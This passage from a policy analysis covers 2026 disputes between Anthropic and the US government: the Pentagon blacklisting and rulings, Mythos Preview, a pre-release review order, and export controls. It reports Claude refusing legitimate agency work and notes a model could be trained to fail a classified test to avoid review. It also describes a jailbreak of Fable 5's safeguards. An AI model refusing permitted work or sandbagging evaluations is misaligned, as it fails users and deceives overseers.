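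It had a different reason for keeping each one. On weapons, Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control, an objection that could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. For example, an agency that had promised to obey the law could still buy separate sets of commercial data on people's movements, purchases and contacts. Analysts could never read it all, but a model could combine it into a file on every American.

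Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Officials objected to letting a supplier decide the matter. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they cannot remove Amodei. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

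Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, had a more practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. Anthropic had offered exceptions as a concession, but they made the military problem worse, because a commander can plan around a fixed rule, while case-by-case permission would give a company a role in a live operation.

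Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, gives a moderate version of the principle for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to work for it, but thinks a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of its product.

However, Anthropic had little control over how the Pentagon used its models, because its limits existed only in a contract. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change a model or switch it off after delivery. If an officer had ignored the terms, the result would probably have been a legal dispute afterwards. The Pentagon could also have bought from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The officials had a good case for refusing Anthropic's terms, but a weaker one for treating them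 as a danger to the country.

### The blacklisting

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might declare it essential under the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Biden had used the same act to impose his reporting duty. Amodei answered that the company could not agree "in good conscience".

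On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and excluded Anthropic's products from Pentagon procurements.

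Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That message is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage American forces.

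The threat to use the Defense Production Act is easier to defend, although the district court thought it inconsistent with calling Anthropic a danger. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and an official worried about losing access to Claude might reasonably want the power to compel delivery.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called that deal's safety measures "safety theater". Competitors gained from Anthropic's exclusion, but some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. TechNet and three other technology trade groups, whose members also sell to the government and could face the same treatment, also filed in support of Anthropic.

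### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in California soon blocked the measures at issue in her case while it continued, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, this meant contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep buying it.

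The final rulings also conflicted.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Must officials fear malicious conduct? | Yes | No |
| Why officials acted | To punish criticism | Because contract talks failed |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

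Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond. The statute before her concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system. By then the government had dropped its argument that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. It also agreed that Claude was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings are opaque, and its remaining reason was that it did not trust the company.

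FASCSA, the statute before the D.C. Circuit, also covers a supplier that may "otherwise manipulate" software. Anthropic argued that manipulation had to be malicious. Two of the three judges disagreed and held that officials needed only a reasonable concern that Claude might fail during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they accepted two pieces of evidence for this concern. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms.

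There is little evidence about refusals. The district court describes what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude rather than the government version. Anthropic fixed the problem after learning of it. The incident still shows that a model can refuse legitimate work without anyone at the company intending it, and no test before deployment can cover every request a soldier might make. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern applies equally to Anthropic's competitors, and the Pentagon excluded none of them.

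Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of how far the majority's reasoning extends. A cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill can also interrupt a military system. The majority mostly deferred to the Pentagon. War with Iran had begun within days of the dispute, and the judges were reluctant to choose the military's suppliers.

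In October, 17 former security officials, including Jake Sullivan, who had set out the reasoning for the 2022 chip controls, asked the full court to reconsider. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion four days before the formal findings, and that developers would stop adopting safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for any safeguard it disliked. They also thought the designation would deprive the military of good technology, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

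Anthropic had petitioned for that rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending going into December, so the designation under the second statute remained in force. Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to grant this one because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

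On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that its terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This complaint was much broader than the February dispute, which concerned two restrictions. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to the same report.

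### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, a day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that much of the government wanted. It was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the company would not offer it to the general public.

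Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing. The project's partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

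Anthropic had an interest in describing its model as extraordinary, so outside tests were important. The UK AI Security Institute's results, released the following week, supported the decision Anthropic had already announced based on its own findings. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

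Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. A true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 per cent would be consistent with 3 successes. But an attacker can try more than once. At 30 per cent per attempt, and if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent.

The simulated network had no defenders watching it, whereas in a real company the first failed attempt might raise an alarm. The results therefore show that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly defended network by itself, but not that it could take over a bank's network.

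Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and then gave government agencies access. By the second half of April, according to press reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying the model and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then defending its blacklisting of Anthropic in court. Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on reviewing models with such abilities before release.

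### Who should get the tools first

OpenAI opened a similar but less restrictive programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 for security workers who verified their identity. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security requests, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argued for "democratizing access" to defensive tools among trusted users because it did not expect such abilities to stay limited to a few actors for long.

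Both companies accepted that defenders should have the tools before the public, but they disagreed about how many defenders to include. The right number depends partly on where the flaws are. If Google repairs a flaw in its browser, the update also protects users outside Glasswing, such as a dentist's office. For flaws in widely used software, giving the model first to a few large companies protects far more people than those with access, and each additional user makes a leak or theft more likely.

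Restricted release does less for flaws particular to one organisation, such as a hospital's badly configured network or a water company's old control software. No one at Apple or Microsoft will find those, so the hospital has to look for itself, and under Glasswing it probably could not use the best tool for doing so. The hospital may even be worse off for a while, because when a large company issues a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then use it against everyone who is slow to update.

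Large firms also gained commercially. Microsoft and Google sell security products, and months with a model that smaller competitors could not buy would help them improve those products. Anthropic chose who received the model, and several recipients were already its investors or suppliers. But they also make the software that most people use, which made them reasonable choices, so the list alone is not enough to show favouritism. A better test would be how soon smaller security firms and public services got access after the main repairs were finished.

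OpenAI's broader approach helps the hospital sooner and brings OpenAI more customers. Its weakness is that an identity check can establish who opened an account, but not what that person will do with it or who else has the password. With thousands of users, OpenAI has to rely on monitoring to catch the ones it should not have admitted.

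## The June 2026 executive order on pre-release review

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided who first received their models most capable of hacking. On 2 June, largely in response to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order that could give the government a role in that decision. The order defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. It invites developers to let officials examine these models before anyone else outside the company receives them.

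### From the May draft to the signed order

An early draft of the order would have made the review compulsory, according to reports cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that by late May the White House had a version ready to sign and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing.

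The order Trump signed in June was nearly identical to the May draft he had abandoned. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, while the draft allowed up to 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

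The shorter period was a compromise between national security officials and opponents of regulation inside the administration, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. It also removed a serious commercial objection. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that 90 days is longer than a product cycle, so a competitor could have overtaken a developer's model while officials were still examining it.

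### What the order sets up

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave three agencies 60 days to design the review: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. They had to build a classified benchmark to test AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model has crossed that threshold.

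The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it was mediocre at finding software flaws.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that such a benchmark is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Biden's threshold, a count of training operations, was cruder, but developers could determine in advance whether they were covered. Under Trump's order, a developer may have to finish the model and then ask the NSA whether it is covered.

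The Commerce Department has a smaller role, although its testing body, CAISI, had been examining models for almost two years. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An intelligence agency will probably publish even less than CAISI, which had released little about its recent work.

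The order also called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities to be set up within 30 days and run with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that chose to join. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Without it, five companies that point similar models at the same open-source project may send its maintainers five reports of one flaw and several reports of flaws that don't exist. The White House later launched Gold Eagle, a program with much the same task, which The Next Web describes as the companion to the model reviews.

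A separate clause directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Project Glasswing had done little to help organizations like these.

### One model through the process

Suppose an American developer has finished a model called Heron that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer plans to give Heron to selected security firms on 1 October and to the public on 1 November.

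The developer first decides whether to ask the government if Heron is covered. It cannot work out the answer alone, because the threshold is classified and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

If the developer asks, the NSA director decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The developer cannot veto the decision, and the order provides no appeal and creates no right that a company could enforce in court. The developer could in practice prevent a designation before release by keeping Heron away from the testers. That stops working on 1 November, when the NSA could test Heron through an ordinary account, because the order does not require the developer's consent for a designation.

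Once the director has designated Heron, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the security firms receive it. This period can begin on 1 September at the earliest. Under the May draft, it could have begun on 3 July. The developer can offer a shorter period or refuse access. The order does not set a standard that the model must meet, or require the developer to change anything if officials find a problem.

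The developer and the government can then choose Heron's first outside users together. The order calls them trusted partners but gives no criteria for selecting them, as Mondaq points out. Officials might suggest an electricity company the developer had overlooked, or object to a foreign customer. The developer can reject either request and use its own list. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced it was expanding access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200.

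The government's 30 days under the order end when the first partners receive Heron. The order requires no further step before the public release on 1 November, and the developer needs no permission to release the model more widely.

However, the developer cannot opt out of the government's powers under other laws. The order's disclaimer provides that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. It doesn't forbid officials to restrict a model under another authority, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. If the Commerce Department sent an is-informed letter, the developer would have to obey it whether or not it had joined the review.

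Two days after the signing, the NYU centre wrote that the disclaimer "slams the door" on an FDA for AI, an agency that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Eight days later, Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models already on sale. The disclaimer did not prevent this, because it had closed off only one legal way to restrict a model.

### What companies, officials and critics wanted

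The largest developers welcomed the order. Anthropic, which was still fighting the Pentagon in court, called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI also approved, but wanted stricter rules. In a strategy paper published the same day, it proposed a legal requirement that CAISI test the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits and whistleblower protections.

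The Decoder attributes OpenAI's position to genuine safety concerns and business interests, noting that compulsory reviews could keep cheaper Chinese open models out of the American market. Even the voluntary scheme favours established companies, because a developer that already has a testing agreement and staff with security clearances can go through a 30-day review with little extra work, while a start-up would need to arrange both.

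Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, the trade body for business software companies, also praised the order's "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). This goes beyond the order, which offers 30 days of access to covered models. But the NSA has a practical reason to ask, because it has to test other models too to find out which ones pass the threshold.

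Free-market critics liked the disclaimer but doubted that it would hold. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics approved of the order's rejection of mandatory licensing. He warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified tests and federal decisions could still become a form of gatekeeping that favours incumbents and gives future administrations leverage over developers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more worried about the choice of trusted partners. He told The Register that it could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Anthropic was at the time.

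### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the agencies had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the official would not say what it contained. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

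White House staff went over the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had an advantage over the others because they had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even they had not seen the final details before the meeting.

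Accounts differ on how many smaller companies took part. Forlini's sources said that a variety of them attended. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites later reporting by Semafor that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Both accounts could be true if a few small companies attended and most did not. Open-source models did come up at the meeting, and Nvidia, whose chief executive favours them, had staff there, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

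Companies that officials had not briefed could either hand over an unreleased model without first reading the terms on confidentiality and intellectual property, or stay out and risk annoying the government. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' concern that officials might be quietly deciding who got a head start.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them and so avoid designation, and foreign hackers could learn which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. These reasons don't apply to the timetable or the criteria for trusted partners. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to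 expect a review.

Secrecy is hardest to justify for the rules on what officials may do with a model during the review. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and for up to 30 days it could have a model better at finding security flaws than anything most defenders have. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the model, but only people who have read the framework know whether the NSA may search for flaws during the review and keep what it finds for its own operations.

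Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling". The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the names of the trusted partners or the reasons for any result.

On 3 August, before the briefing, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to the administration. They asked for an unclassified explanation within 30 days of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that an "ad hoc and unpredictable" process would push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. This worry is plausible for a foreign bank choosing a model to build its software on, but it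 applies more to sudden withdrawals than to a 30-day review before anyone has started using the model.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Two technology policy groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation, led the effort. Democrats renewed their demands in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

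The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters especially to Britain, because its AI Security Institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework contributed to this.

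### The reviews that companies have disclosed

The government was reviewing models before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The company said the government had asked for the limit. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. OpenAI launched the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

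Google said on 21 July that it had made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release. OpenAI later did the same with Astra, the first model it rated as having a critical level of cyber capability. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reported that Altman said the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it". He called the process productive. OpenAI's rating is not an NSA designation, so the Astra review does not show that the director has ever used the power to designate a covered model.

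The order does not require either side to disclose a review, so there may have been other reviews. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met six companies about a separate accord from September, to set dates for internal controls and outside auditors (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

### How voluntary the scheme is

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form". But *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called it an involuntary licensing regime in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion in August.

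GPT-5.6 is their best evidence, because the government asked for more than the order provides. The order gives officials time with a model before trusted partners receive it, but no role in approving the public release. OpenAI still delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 until officials were satisfied. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI very likely considered that example. That dispute led Anthropic to make commitments to the government on 30 June.

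But OpenAI had also publicly asked for mandatory testing, so it might have cooperated without any threat. The disclosed reviews show that large developers comply when officials ask. None involved a developer that refused, so they don't show whether officials would forbid release without permission, as a licensing system does. It is still unclear what would happen to a developer that refused, though the Anthropic case gives developers reason to fear the consequences.

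The government can also put pressure on developers through procurement. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a developer might reasonably fear similar treatment if it refused a review. However, that dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and the order does not make participation a condition of any contract. Using procurement as a punishment also has a drawback for the government. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 because of the supply chain dispute, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA is responsible for judging the most capable hacking models, and Mythos 5 is one of them.

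The classified threshold also makes the scheme less voluntary. A developer near the threshold has to start the process to find out whether its model is covered. Withdrawing is then harder, because officials know that the model exists and may know how dangerous it is. A company well below the frontier can probably ignore the scheme.

The lack of a statute explains why the order is voluntary. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made review mandatory except under an existing law or a new one from Congress. The five senators want Congress to write a public framework that companies and customers can understand. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in mid-September to take up AI legislation, just before the House recessed until after the midterm elections.

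A statute could give developers more protection than a voluntary scheme does. A law that required a licence could also set deadlines, require officials to give reasons and let a company challenge a refusal in court. A company that delays a release because an official asked it to has no formal decision to challenge and can't show that officials treated a competitor better. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly makes one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. It proposes that Congress consider giving the president an explicit power to restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

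## Export controls on two Anthropic models, June 2026

Ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night. Commerce cleared one of them for selected American organisations on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. The public regained access to the other model on 1 July.

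### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 was released with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers passed requests about hacking or dangerous biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, for defensive security work.

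Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn reported that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release, although no law required its approval.

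NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House on Thursday 11 June that people could bypass Fable's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had already bypassed them, and the model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from exaggerating. The warning doesn't mean Amazon wanted the model withdrawn, and the company has not discussed what it told officials.

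The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be accurate if the afternoon call was the first to set a deadline.

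Anthropic had learned what the threat was before the order arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that in a series of calls, the company argued that the bypass was simple and that users could get the same results from other models. Officials were not persuaded. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Dario Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

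Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

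### Why Americans lost access too

The letter covered deemed exports as well as exports to foreign destinations, so a French engineer needed a licence whether working in Texas or in Paris. If it had covered only foreign destinations, Anthropic could have complied by blocking connections from abroad, as many online services do, while still serving customers in the United States.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Even a passport check would have blocked green-card holders, whom the rule does not cover. Company accounts were harder to check, because one account may serve thousands of employees. Anthropic knew which organisations had Mythos 5, but not the citizenship of everyone who worked there.

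The letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Commerce did not exempt Anthropic's foreign employees until 26 June.

The threat of criminal penalties and the lack of time to build a nationality check were enough to explain why Anthropic cut off access for everyone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it did make American customers feel the order's effects.

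R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because enforcement depends on tracking goods by serial number. But a closed model has a very effective chokepoint in its developer's servers, and Anthropic took less than five hours to turn the models off worldwide. The shutdown points to a different difficulty, since Anthropic had no way to block foreigners without also cutting off Americans.

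### Two accounts of the danger

According to Dawn, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He did not explain how such users would use them. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might try to copy the model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

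David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account on X the next day. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to produce a working cyber weapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. In his view, the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety, and the administration had acted reluctantly.

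Other officials said much the same anonymously. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for damaging the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). A White House official also told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered.

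There was a reasonable case for a short pause. Anthropic itself had said in April that a model of this kind was too dangerous to release without restrictions. Fable gave the public access to such a model behind a set of filters, and two days later the White House received a warning that the filters had a flaw. Officials could not know that afternoon how serious the flaw was. Taking the model down for a few days would have done little harm compared with a serious attack on a bank or a power company.

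Anthropic said the weakness did not expose anything dangerous. On 12 June it described the vulnerabilities shown in the demonstration as minor and already known. By 30 June it had compared Fable's results with those of weaker models and reported that "many less capable models", including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit code could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

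If those results are right, they considerably weaken the official case for barring foreigners from Fable, because a Chinese intelligence officer could have gotten the same code from Kimi K2.7.

But these are Anthropic's tests of its own product, and they checked only whether other models could match what Fable did in Amazon's report. The fact that eight models can exploit an easy flaw doesn't show whether Fable, with the same bypass, could have exploited a hard one. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to a Mythos-level model, but describes no test of that claim. Anthropic also left the exploit code out of its first public statement and mentioned it only on 30 June.

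CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and repaired versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it does not cover the comparison with weaker models. It is still awkward for Lutnick, because CAISI belongs to his own department and the original safeguards were in place when he sent the letter. The NSA's reported verification is less useful to either side, because it presumably confirmed that the bypass worked, which Anthropic never denied.

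On the first night of the lockdown, an official gave Axios' *Scoop* a different reason for it, saying the government first needed to strengthen its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Repairing Fable would not have strengthened those systems. Commerce later tied its approvals to Anthropic's work on the models' risks, so the bypass was probably the more important reason.

Some observers suspected that the order was punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote that "every passing day" proved him right to have thrown the company out. Rozenshtein says the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities.

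However, the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the administration lifted the controls within three weeks, and officials asked OpenAI to limit a new model in the same month. Distrust may well have made officials quicker to act and Amodei slower to agree. He took little part in the later negotiations, which Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, handled. People familiar with the talks said this reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

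### Whether access to a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. One, a section of the 2018 export control statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries.

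Those countries include China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide requirement. Commerce could reply that a ban on a few nationalities would be easy to evade, because a Russian agent would not sign up as a Russian, but that is a better reason to check customers than to require licences for all foreign nationals.

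Commerce also had to say what the controlled item was. The statute defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. In his letter, Lutnick named the two models but not those other items. Rozenshtein argues that the weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. A control on the weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's foreign employees but no ordinary users, because the weights never leave the company's servers.

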